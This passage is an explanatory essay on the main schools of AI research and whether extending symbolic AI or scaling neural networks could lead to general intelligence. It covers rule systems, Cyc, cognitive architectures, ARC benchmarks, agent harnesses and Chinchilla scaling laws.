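# From today's schools of AI research to the architecture of a future general intelligence

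## What are the schools of AI research, and what does extending one mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to build machines that can reason, learn, use language and do other things for which people need intelligence. It took its name from the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal did not define intelligence, and researchers have disagreed ever since about what intelligence consists of. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how early researchers picked out particular abilities, such as problem-solving or the use of language, and often judged progress by the standards of their own programme.

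Programmes of this sort grew into schools, which are communities of researchers who share a view of what intelligence consists of and how to build it. When one school's methods and assumptions guide most of the work in the field, they make up the field's paradigm. A machine's architecture is its parts, how they connect and how information flows between them. The schools matter for any guess about the architecture of a future machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, because people can only extrapolate from the designs they already have.

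### The schools

Two schools, symbolic AI and connectionism, have dominated AI research since the 1950s. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes them by what they imitate, which is thought for symbolic AI and the brain for connectionism.

A symbolic system stores knowledge as explicit symbols and derives new statements from old ones by formal rules. Given that all metals conduct electricity and that copper is a metal, it derives that copper conducts electricity, and anyone can read the steps. According to a panel of AAAI (2025), a scholarly society for AI researchers, the attraction is that sound formal reasoning guarantees correct conclusions, while other reasoning yields only plausible ones. Engineers still rely on that guarantee when they use logic solvers to verify computer hardware. But Nguyen writes that symbolic systems performed poorly outside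 carefully constrained settings.

Connectionism builds intelligence from networks of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, the system learns. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. Training then repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The network processes an example; a formula, the loss, measures how wrong the output is; and an algorithm known as backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then shifts a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

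new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, w is the weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Nobody writes down the resulting knowledge, and it is hard to read off the weights.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network first trained to predict text. At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

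Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of a correct answer. An agent acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how a neural network learned in this way in 2013 to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. Developers now apply the method to LLMs after training them to predict text. The model writes a whole answer, a grader scores it, and in the simplest version each weight w changes in proportion to (R − b) × ∂ln p/∂w, where R is the reward, b the average reward and p the probability of that answer. Answers that score above the average become more probable. Nguyen records a much stronger view, held by some researchers, that intelligence may largely consist of optimisation against well-chosen rewards.

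Embodied AI treats the body as essential to intelligence. According to the AAAI panel, this school hypothesizes that intelligence emerges as a physical body continually interacts with a real environment. Text is a poor source of mundane knowledge because writers leave out what they assume every reader knows, and an agent that only watches video does not learn how to act. A closely related group of researchers wants a learned world model, which predicts how surroundings will change in response to actions, whether or not the model is used in a robot.

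Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, on the view that each does well what the other does badly. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) lists image recognition and text generation as strengths of neural networks, and logical inference and trial-and-error search as strengths of symbolic systems.

Another group of researchers treats the brain as a working design to copy. Some would scan a particular brain and simulate it. Others would find out how brains learn and build a new system that uses the same kinds of algorithms. This hypothetical system is called brain-like AGI. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) follows the brain more loosely, matching human cognitive functions such as memory with computational counterparts. Evolutionary methods need no theory of intelligence. A program generates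 many variants of a candidate, keeps those that do best on some task, and repeats the process with new variants of those.

The number of schools is partly a matter of convention. Nguyen separates connectionism from classical statistical learning, the tradition of linear classifiers and decision trees. The AAAI panel itself calls the division into symbolic and neural paradigms a cartoon view of the history.

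### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means an AI system that can learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. More precise definitions differ in whether they focus on the work a system can do or on how little experience it needs to learn something new. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

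The choice of standard affects which school looks close to general intelligence. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system that Case and Danger built in 2026 without any neural network. AlexNot solves the coloured-grid puzzles of the benchmark ARC-AGI-2 by evolving short symbolic programs, and it got 13.33% of the public tasks right with 30 seconds of processor time for each. It is nowhere near meeting OpenAI's standard, because it could not do any paid job. By a standard of learning efficiency, it counts slightly in favour of the symbolic and evolutionary schools, because it was not trained on any text. The LLM GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, but only after training on an immense body of human text. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, defined intelligence in 2019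 as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it starts with and its experience. Under that definition, the training text must count as one or the other, which reduces an LLM's lead, but nobody has agreed how to calculate by how much.

ARC Prize's measure is narrower, and LLMs do very well on it. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into small turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median human player. ARC Prize still declined to call it an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. The scores also don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition. EconoTimes (2026), a business news site, points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its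 test of occupational tasks.

The importance of the embodied school also depends on how AGI is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that "most economically valuable work" leaves the list of occupations open until somebody applies the definition. Robots are indispensable if the list includes plumbing and nursing, but a machine without a body could qualify if the list covers only desk work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately excludes motor skills, treating them as a matter of actuators rather than mind. A believer in embodiment would say this assumes from the start that intelligence doesn't need a body.

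### Four levels of novelty

People who say that AGI needs "a new paradigm" can mean changes of very different sizes. The largest would be a new basic material, replacing both the rules that people write for symbolic systems and the weights that training sets in connectionist ones. The whole field would then have to rebuild from its foundations. A new training signal would be a smaller change. Text prediction and reward can both shape the same network, using the same arithmetic to adjust each weight, so a developer might swap in another signal, such as predicting what a camera will record next, without changing the rest.

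A change in network design does not alter the material or the signal. One such change was the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all LLMs. Its central mechanism, attention, lets each position in a text draw directly on every earlier position, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. The outermost part is the system of tools and memory around the model, which engineers call the harness. It is ordinary software that determines what enters the model's input, which tools the model can call and what the model keeps from one step to the next.

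Results from 2026 suggest that the harness, which sounds like the least important of the four, can substantially change a model's score. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. At the same "high" reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% for $40,705 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 with the alternative. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and NVIDIA (2026) took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by building a different agent system around it. The harness can even change how models rank. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with preserved reasoning but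 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

Confusing the levels can make a reasonable claim look refuted or a doubtful one look safe. Qureshi and colleagues argued in 2025 that neither further scaling nor further training by reward would produce AGI, because the limits of LLMs lay in their architecture. They counted persistent memory among the missing pieces. Harnesses have since supplied some of that memory, as files and preserved reasoning, without changing the network. Qureshi and colleagues were therefore partly wrong about the whole system, but they still have a case about the network, since an agent that writes notes during a game finishes with the same weights it had at the start. Continual learning would be different, because the network itself would retain new experience without losing old skills.

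### Three kinds of extrapolation

Extending a school can mean using its existing method on a larger scale. Scaling an LLM, for example, means applying the same procedure with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mainly its weights). Researchers have fitted regular curves, called scaling laws, to how performance changes as these increase. Scaling requires money and hardware, but no new idea about intelligence.

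Extending a school can also mean keeping its core and adding a missing part. For example, someone might think that an LLM would be generally intelligent if it could keep learning after its release. Such a forecast depends on the prospects of building the missing part. Those prospects are excellent for a file store, but continual learning may not yet exist in the form required, and calling it a "missing piece" can hide the whole difficulty.

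The remaining option is to combine a method with one from another school. The classic example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that samples possible continuations of a game, had greatly strengthened Go programs from 2006 onwards but, according to Plaat, not enough to beat world champions. AlphaGo succeeded by combining it with deep reinforcement learning. Both methods already worked separately, so the extrapolation was comparatively safe, at least in hindsight. Combinations tend to fail where the output of one method has to become usable input for the other.

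### A modern agent, part by part

Consider an AI agent of late 2026. At its centre is a transformer, which its developers trained first on text prediction and then by reward. It can call a code interpreter, which executes programs, and a proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. Sorted by origin, the parts come out like this:

| Part | School of origin | Level |
|---|---|---|
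| Network of learned weights | Connectionist | Basic material |
| Transformer design | Connectionist | Network design |
| Text prediction | Connectionist, with roots in statistics | Training signal |
| Reward for good results | Reinforcement learning | Training signal |
| Code interpreter | Symbolic, in that it follows explicit rules exactly | Surrounding system |
| Proof checker | Symbolic | Surrounding system |
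| Notes and files that outlast one session | No school in particular | Surrounding system |

Apart from the proof checker, these components are close to those of the system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), which runs an open LLM with 176 billion parameters. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, independent agents write and test programs that transform the grid, and another component inspects and revises the results. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent tests a hypothesis about the rules with a short burst of actions, then records in its files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. One submission to each contest used weights from reinforcement learning. The best submissions scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder credits the performance to many complementary choices rather than to any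 single component.

Both schools deserve credit here. Symbolic AI always promised machines that state, test and discard explicit rules, and here a neural network writes those rules. GPT-6 Astra went further in the same direction. It invented a compact algebraic shorthand for the state of each game, and when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own maze solver and then a separate program to model moving patrols. A connectionist system thus produced a symbolic model of the game as it played. The interpreter has nothing to run until the network writes code, but without the interpreter the network would have to carry out every calculation itself, with no guarantee that the steps are right. Nguyen observes that an LLM inherits the reliability of the tools it calls, so correctness comes to depend on using them properly, which is a skill the network learned.

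So the labels "symbolic" and "connectionist" can still classify the parts of such an agent, but no longer the whole agent. Researchers dispute whether this kind of tool use makes an LLM a neurosymbolic system, and the table does not settle the question. The labels are still useful for identifying where a missing ability might come from. Frieder's agent writes rules about a game into its files and does not train any weights on the game. If longer files and better search through them would not turn these notes into lasting skill, the agent needs a new idea, perhaps one nobody has had yet. Every school faces the same question of whether extending its current methods would supply what it still lacks for general intelligence, or whether it needs a new idea.

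## Can hand-written symbols and rules be extended to general intelligence?

The founders of symbolic AI were confident that a machine that manipulates symbols has everything general intelligence requires. Newell and Simon gave the classic statement of this view in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a 1975 lecture published in 1976: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

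### The physical symbol system hypothesis

A symbol in this sense is a physical pattern, such as an arrangement of charges in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, copy, change and delete expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can also interpret expressions that designate processes, meaning it can carry out those processes, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. Newell and Simon add that a symbol may stand for any expression, that the system can build and alter expressions freely, and that it has practically unlimited room for them. General-purpose computers come close to meeting all these conditions.

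Newell and Simon use "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour with the same scope as human behaviour. In any real situation, the system acts in a way that suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. Their sufficiency claim is that any large enough symbol system can be organised to behave this way, and their necessity claim is that anything that does, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

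Symbols may be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient, or the reverse. A generally intelligent machine with no designating symbols would refute only the claim that they are necessary. The claim that they are sufficient is much harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed program was too small or badly organised.

In 1976, the evidence that symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence was a growing collection of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work or played chess about as well as a serious amateur. The evidence that they were necessary came from psychologists, who had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then written symbolic programs that went through similar steps. Newell and Simon also cited the lack of an equally specific rival theory. That argument no longer holds, because neural networks are a specific rival and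 developers now build the strongest AI systems around them. It is less clear that LLMs refute the claim that symbol systems are necessary. Their weights are not symbols in the 1976 sense, but an agent that writes and runs programs handles expressions that designate processes, so the agent as a whole may qualify as a symbol system.

The hypothesis also does not specify who writes the symbols, so it could be true even if people can never write enough of them by hand. The symbolic school spent decades and a good deal of money testing whether people can.

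### A rule system at work

Suppose a bicycle-hire shop runs a program with five rules:

1. If a bike is in the yard, it is outdoors.
2. If it is raining and a bike is outdoors without a cover, the bike is wet.
3. If a bike is wet and has a steel chain, the chain may rust.
4. If a bike's chain may rust, the mechanic must oil it.
5. If the mechanic must oil a bike's chain, the bike comes off the hire list.

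The rules are stored in a long-term memory, and a working memory holds the current facts. Most programs of this kind run on a recognise-act cycle, described by Langley (2017) in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*. The program compares the rules with working memory, selects one whose conditions all match, carries out its action and starts again.

A clerk enters four facts: it is raining, bike 7 is in the yard, it has no cover, and its chain is steel. At first only rule 1 adds a new fact, that bike 7 is outdoors. With that fact in memory, rule 2 fires and adds that the bike is wet. This satisfies rule 3, and after five cycles bike 7 is off the hire list. If the owner wants to know why, the program can print every step.

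On a sunny day, a customer rides bike 8 into a canal and brings it back wet. The clerk records the accident, but no rule mentions canals and rule 2 applies only when it rains, so the program doesn't conclude that the bike is wet, and the shop hires it out. Later, during a storm, bike 9 is in the yard without a cover, but inside a closed van. The program concludes that bike 9 is wet and takes it off the list, even though it is dry.

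The shop can add a rule about canals and an exception for vans. It will then need more rules for tarpaulins with holes and staff who hose down muddy bikes. Each new rule is easy to write, but it does little to prevent the next omission and can interact badly with the old ones.

### Four obstacles to adding more rules

The first obstacle is the cost of the knowledge. Expert systems, the commercial successes of 1980s AI, were larger versions of the bike program, with rules that engineers extracted from specialists. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives as examples R1, which configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and the medical program MYCIN. Typical estimates put investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Several companies sold "shells", which were inference programs without rules, but the business failed because customers wanted the rules. Acquiring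 and encoding a specialist's knowledge was most of the cost, and the spending had to continue as the world changed. Engineers came to call this the knowledge bottleneck. Rule-processing survived as a feature of Oracle and other database systems, so it is useful as a component but hardly a candidate for general intelligence.

Expert systems were also brittle. They became unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, and their output didn't show when this happened. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that such programs usually do not recognise their own limitations. The bike program, for example, treats the van exactly as it treats the open yard.

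McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described another obstacle, the frame problem, in 1969. Suppose the mechanic wheels bike 7 indoors. Anyone would assume that the bike is still red, that bike 8 has not moved and that the shop still owns both. In ordinary logic, a rule that states only what moving a bike changes doesn't imply any of this. Somebody also has to state what each action leaves unchanged. For A kinds of action and F kinds of fact, that can take nearly A × F statements, or nearly 100,000 for a hundred kinds of action and a thousand kinds of fact.

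Logicians have found compact answers to this narrow version of the problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write a single axiom for each changeable fact, covering everything that can make it true or false. The author still has to list every cause, though, and one who forgot canals will get bike 8 wrong. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a softer approach, in which confidence in a fact decays along a curve suited to that kind of fact. Someone who owns a house today probably owned it two years ago, unless a divorce or a sale intervened. A harder problem remains, which is to find the few facts that an event might affect without checking millions of others.

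The last obstacle is grounding symbols in perception. "Wet" in rule 2 is linked to symbols in other rules, but only the clerk connects any of them to an actual bicycle. Without the clerk, the program needs some way to get from camera pixels to symbols. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (Serov, 2026) sets a strict standard here: an agent should form its own symbols from noisy, continuous input, with no meanings installed in advance. Researchers have proposed several solutions, but none is general by that standard. A bike shop could manage with less, since a neural network trained on labelled photographs would recognise a wet bike well enough. Serov objects that the people who choose the photographs have already fixed the categories. That may not matter much to the shop, but its program would then rely on learning, not hand-written rules, for perception.

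### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat thought that the knowledge bottleneck and brittleness both came from programs lacking the general knowledge people fall back on when their expertise runs out. In 1984 he started the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to enter that knowledge by hand.

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explains why Cyc could not simply learn by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. A reader can tell which group is meant by knowing something about police and demonstrators, but a program that has to get such knowledge from text must first understand the text. Lenat's solution was to write enough common sense by hand for automatic learning to take over. He recalled that he and Mary Shepherd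 had known from the start that they had little chance of success.

Lenat and colleagues sounded more hopeful in their published plan, which allowed roughly ten years for the project. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, mostly a paragraph long, and they estimated that encoding them at one paragraph per person per day would take about 150 person-years. They would also encode what the encyclopedia's writers had assumed every reader knew. At the time, each article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. They acknowledged that they would have to rethink the entire project if they could not represent an example of each of about 400 kinds of article within a few years.

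Four years later, in *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported that Cyc had half a million entries and that each new fact was taking less work to add. He expected the number of entries to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again, to 50 million, by the end of 1994. He thought that at about that point it would take less work to let Cyc learn mostly on its own, and he jokingly gave the date as September 1, 1994.

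By 1995 the team had spent a person-century writing about a million axioms, using roughly 100,000 basic concepts. The count may not be comparable with the earlier one, and Lenat called exact numbers a red herring, because one general rule that different professions are usually unrelated can replace a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons". The missed deadline is harder to excuse. Automatic learning was due in 1994, but Cyc was still "moving toward" it. It took until 2016 for MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* to announce that the system was ready for use. Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

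Cyc worked in the sense that it drew sensible conclusions from what people had entered. Its axioms included that people must be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Most axioms were true only by default, and each belonged to one or more explicit contexts, so a rule that hearts are out of sight did not have to hold during heart surgery. When defaults conflicted, the program compared arguments for and against a conclusion. One prototype searched company records for absurdities, such as employees listed as hired before they were born. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, organisations including the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic turned to Cyc for help with preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases.

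Speed was a constant problem. A logic rich enough to express "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the prize" makes general inference far too slow. Cyc's engineers therefore added specialised shortcuts, two dozen of them by 1989, and gave up any guarantee that the program would find every conclusion that follows from its axioms. Lenat and Marcus say that this let Cyc reason in real time. That was an achievement, but it did not enable the program to learn by itself.

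Lenat's 1989 essay opens by asking why learning programs do not keep going until they are generally intelligent, and offers Cyc as the remedy. Cyc is therefore hard to dismiss as a test of whether symbolic AI extends to general intelligence on the grounds that it makes no claim to general intelligence, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) remark in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*. Its secrecy is a better reason to doubt that the test was fair. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers possibly because it was a closed system. Even Wolfram (2023), who called the project a magnificent experiment in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, never managed to use it.

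Openness might have brought Cyc more users, but it would not have made the central forecast correct. Lenat had argued that statistics could not determine who "they" are in the sentence about the police, so hand-written knowledge had to come first. LLMs now routinely interpret such sentences after training on text, without hand-written common sense. Cyc is therefore strong evidence against extending symbolic AI by entering more knowledge by hand. It is much weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim, which does not require the knowledge to be hand-written.

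### Soar, ACT-R and the addition of parts

Cognitive architectures extend the school by adding mechanisms instead of facts. Langley defines one as a theory of the parts of cognition that stay constant over time and across tasks. The architecture includes the memories and the processes that use them, but not the contents of the memories, which change.

Soar, which Newell helped to create in the 1980s, combines rules with search. Suppose the mechanic has time to oil only one of two wet bikes and no rule determines which. Soar treats this as an impasse, opens a subproblem and works through the consequences of each choice. If oiling bike 7 first would save a noon booking, it chooses bike 7. A mechanism called chunking then stores a new rule, roughly that the bike with the earlier booking goes first, so the next such case needs no search. This is a limited kind of learning, because it speeds up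 conclusions that Soar could already reach but adds no new facts about the world, such as facts about canals.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, aims mainly to explain human performance. It keeps facts in a separate memory and gives each one an activation that rises with use and fades with time. In the standard equation the base level is

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^−0.5)

where tⱼ is the number of seconds since the fact's j-th use. If the system used a fact 4 seconds ago and 16 seconds ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 and B is about −0.29. After a single use 100 seconds ago B is about −2.3, and retrieval is slower and more likely to fail. People forget in much the same pattern.

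Both systems have gained new parts over the years. Soar began with rules as its only long-term memory. It now also has separate memories for facts and past episodes, and numerical scores that help it choose between actions. Versions of Soar have controlled a robot and modelled fighter pilots in simulated air battles. Langley regards skill learning as one of the field's clear successes.

Researchers have put a lot of effort into this approach. In their survey, Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that about 300 cognitive architectures existed, and examined 84 that had at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Of these, 49 were still in development, by a generous standard that required only one publication, website update or code change within the past year. The survey also covered more than 900 practical projects. These show that the architectures can be reused,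 but not that any one system is general, because developers normally have to supply the knowledge for each new application. Only a few of the architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, explicitly aim at AGI. Most architectures started after 2000 are hybrids that mix symbolic methods with others, so the field has largely moved away from purely symbolic designs.

A two-sentence story shows what traditional architectures still lacked in 2017. John wants a raise, and he tells his boss he knows where she went on the evening she told her husband she was working late. Any adult would recognise this as blackmail. Langley writes that a traditional architecture can represent every fact in the story but would have difficulty understanding it. A rule fires only when all its conditions match, and the story leaves most of them out, so the reader has to supply plausible assumptions. Langley suggests some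 form of partial matching or reasoning by analogy, but leaves open whether such abilities need a change to the architecture or only more knowledge, which is a large question to remain unanswered after forty years of work.

### The objections of Dreyfus and Brooks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of trouble in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A rule applies only in some circumstances, so a program needs further rules to recognise them. Those rules also apply only in some circumstances, and the regress has no obvious end. Dreyfus argued that people escape it because their understanding rests on bodily skills and practical concerns rather than a list of facts. If he was right, the understanding that Cyc's staff were trying to record cannot be written down.

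Newell and Simon's general reply to philosophical critics was that the hypothesis is empirical, so only evidence can defeat it. Lenat gave a more practical reply, that Cyc had to cover only the common cases and that defaults could stop the regress wherever people ordinarily stop it. Cyc could not easily reason about an exotic mathematical set of moments between three and four o'clock, but neither can most people. The evidence since then favours Dreyfus on rules. It gives less support to the idea that common sense needs a body, because LLMs have acquired a good deal of common sense from text alone.

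In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued on engineering grounds that designers should do without a central symbolic model of the world. His robots instead had layers of simple control circuits. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, another might make it wander about, and a higher layer could override the ones below it. Such a robot largely avoids the frame problem because it can look again instead of having to deduce what has stayed the same.

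Simon and Alonso Vera replied in 1993 that these robots were symbol systems too, since their internal states stood for things outside and guided action. Those states meet the very broad 1976 definition of designation, but the robots fit the other conditions badly because a fixed set of circuits cannot build new expressions at will. The symbolic school had a stronger reply, which was that tasks like avoiding a chair do not require long-term planning. None of Brooks's robots came near general intelligence, so they could not refute the necessity claim. They did expose a weakness in the symbolic approach, however. When researchers gave Soar and ACT-R bodies, they added modules for sensing and movement that, Langley says, were arguably not part of the core theories.

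### Symbolic projects in 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious surviving project is OpenCog Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a mostly new design for AGI at the human level and beyond. It mixes methods and is far from a pure rule system. There is little public evidence of what it can do. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a report that by 2025 Hyperon was supporting pilots in games, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robotics. A list of pilots on such a site is weak evidence that Hyperon is useful, let alone general.

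In a 2026 post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Ben Goertzel, who leads the project, acknowledges that it is hard to extend a system by adding parts. He writes that taking a method from promising early results to practical scale always involves reworking the algorithm, its representation of knowledge and its connections to other components. Doing this for dozens of components at once, after combining them blindly, becomes an intractable optimisation problem, he argues. His argument is plausible because even 30 components have 435 possible pairings. Goertzel proposes adding and testing parts gradually under human guidance, which is sensible but gives no idea of how long the work would take.

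Other researchers have kept the symbols and rules but tried to avoid writing them all by hand. AlexNot, the puzzle solver from the previous section, evolves its symbolic programs. Soar researchers, including its co-creator John Laird, have used an LLM to give an agent knowledge about a new task, which the agent checks and repairs before acting on it. The LLM approach looks much more promising for general intelligence, because an LLM can supply knowledge on almost any subject. It also makes the prospects of symbolic AI depend heavily on how capable neural networks can become.

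## Can scaling up today's large neural networks produce general intelligence?

The simplest forecast about AGI is that it will be a bigger version of today's LLMs. The safety researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "prosaic AGI" for general intelligence built without any fundamentally new idea about what intelligence is. Most of the researchers AAAI polled in 2025 doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI. But "scaling" now covers more than it did when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and the evidence for some kinds of scaling is much better than for others.

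### The recipe

The developers of a leading LLM follow roughly four steps, and a small problem can illustrate what each one contributes. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 999 that are divisible by 3 or 7 but not both, and the answer is 381.

The developers first train the network to predict text, using trillions of tokens. It learns facts, languages and the many ways people write out solutions. If someone then types in the problem, the network continues with likely text, which might be a worked solution, a bare guess or another exam question, because all of these follow such problems on the web.

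The model is then trained by reward on tasks that a program can check. It writes, say, eight solutions, and the program compares each final number with the correct answer, 381. If two are right and each earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes each correct solution more likely, with a weight of +0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of −0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Habits such as checking a step become more common because solutions that include them are more likely to end in the right number.

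A trained model can reason at length before it answers. The network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so to write 381 straight away it would have to solve the whole problem in one pass. If it first writes that there are 333 multiples of 3, 142 of 7 and 47 of 21, those numbers become part of its input, and only 333 + 142 − 2 × 47 is left to calculate. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of that name, dates this technique to 2022. The technique led to a second kind of scaling, which uses more computation to produce each answer instead of to train the model.

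The last step is to add tools. The model can write a one-line program that tests all 999 numbers, and the interpreter does the arithmetic.

Developers can put more computation into any of these steps. From 2019 to 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the field mainly scaled the first step, text prediction, and the best-known scaling law covers only that step.

### What a scaling law predicts

That law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

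L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite network and finite data.

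The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For these values the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

and for ten times as many of both it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training computation grows roughly with N × D, so this improvement takes roughly a hundred times as much computation. It raises the geometric mean probability the network assigns to the correct next token from about 14% to about 16%.

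A small drop in the average loss can hide a large change in a few tokens. Suppose that ten tokens in a text of a thousand are the answers to sums. A network that learns arithmetic, and so raises the probability it gives each answer from 0.01 to 0.9, lowers its average loss by 0.045, over a third of the gain from the tenfold increase. Slightly better guesses about punctuation throughout the text could lower the loss by the same amount. Because the formula predicts only the average loss, it can't distinguish between these two improvements or predict which abilities will appear.

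Even a perfect formula for the loss would not have let a forecaster predict progress on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle benchmarks. François Chollet recalled, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024. Training on the benchmark's public puzzles helped o3, but its main novelty was that it had learned by reward to reason at length.

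Developers got more practical use out of the law. It implied that they should scale parameters and data in equal proportion, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on only one or two. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio of 20 is optimal only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller network on more text, because smaller networks are cheaper to run.

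The constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure. They fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original optimiser had stopped too early because the team had averaged its errors instead of adding them. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other results, while the new ones agree with 20.

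With the corrected constants, unrounded, the tenfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. Chinchilla was therefore closer to the floor than its makers thought, which leaves less to gain from this kind of scaling. Another of the three original fitting methods, which approximates the curve for each computing budget with a parabola, also has systematic biases, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). Different sets of constants can also fit the same training runs about equally well, a problem examined in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). Such errors hardly matter to a company planning its next model, but they grow when someone extrapolates across many orders of magnitude. Using the formula to predict when AGI will arrive would also require knowing the loss at which general intelligence appears, which nobody knows.

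### The bitter lesson

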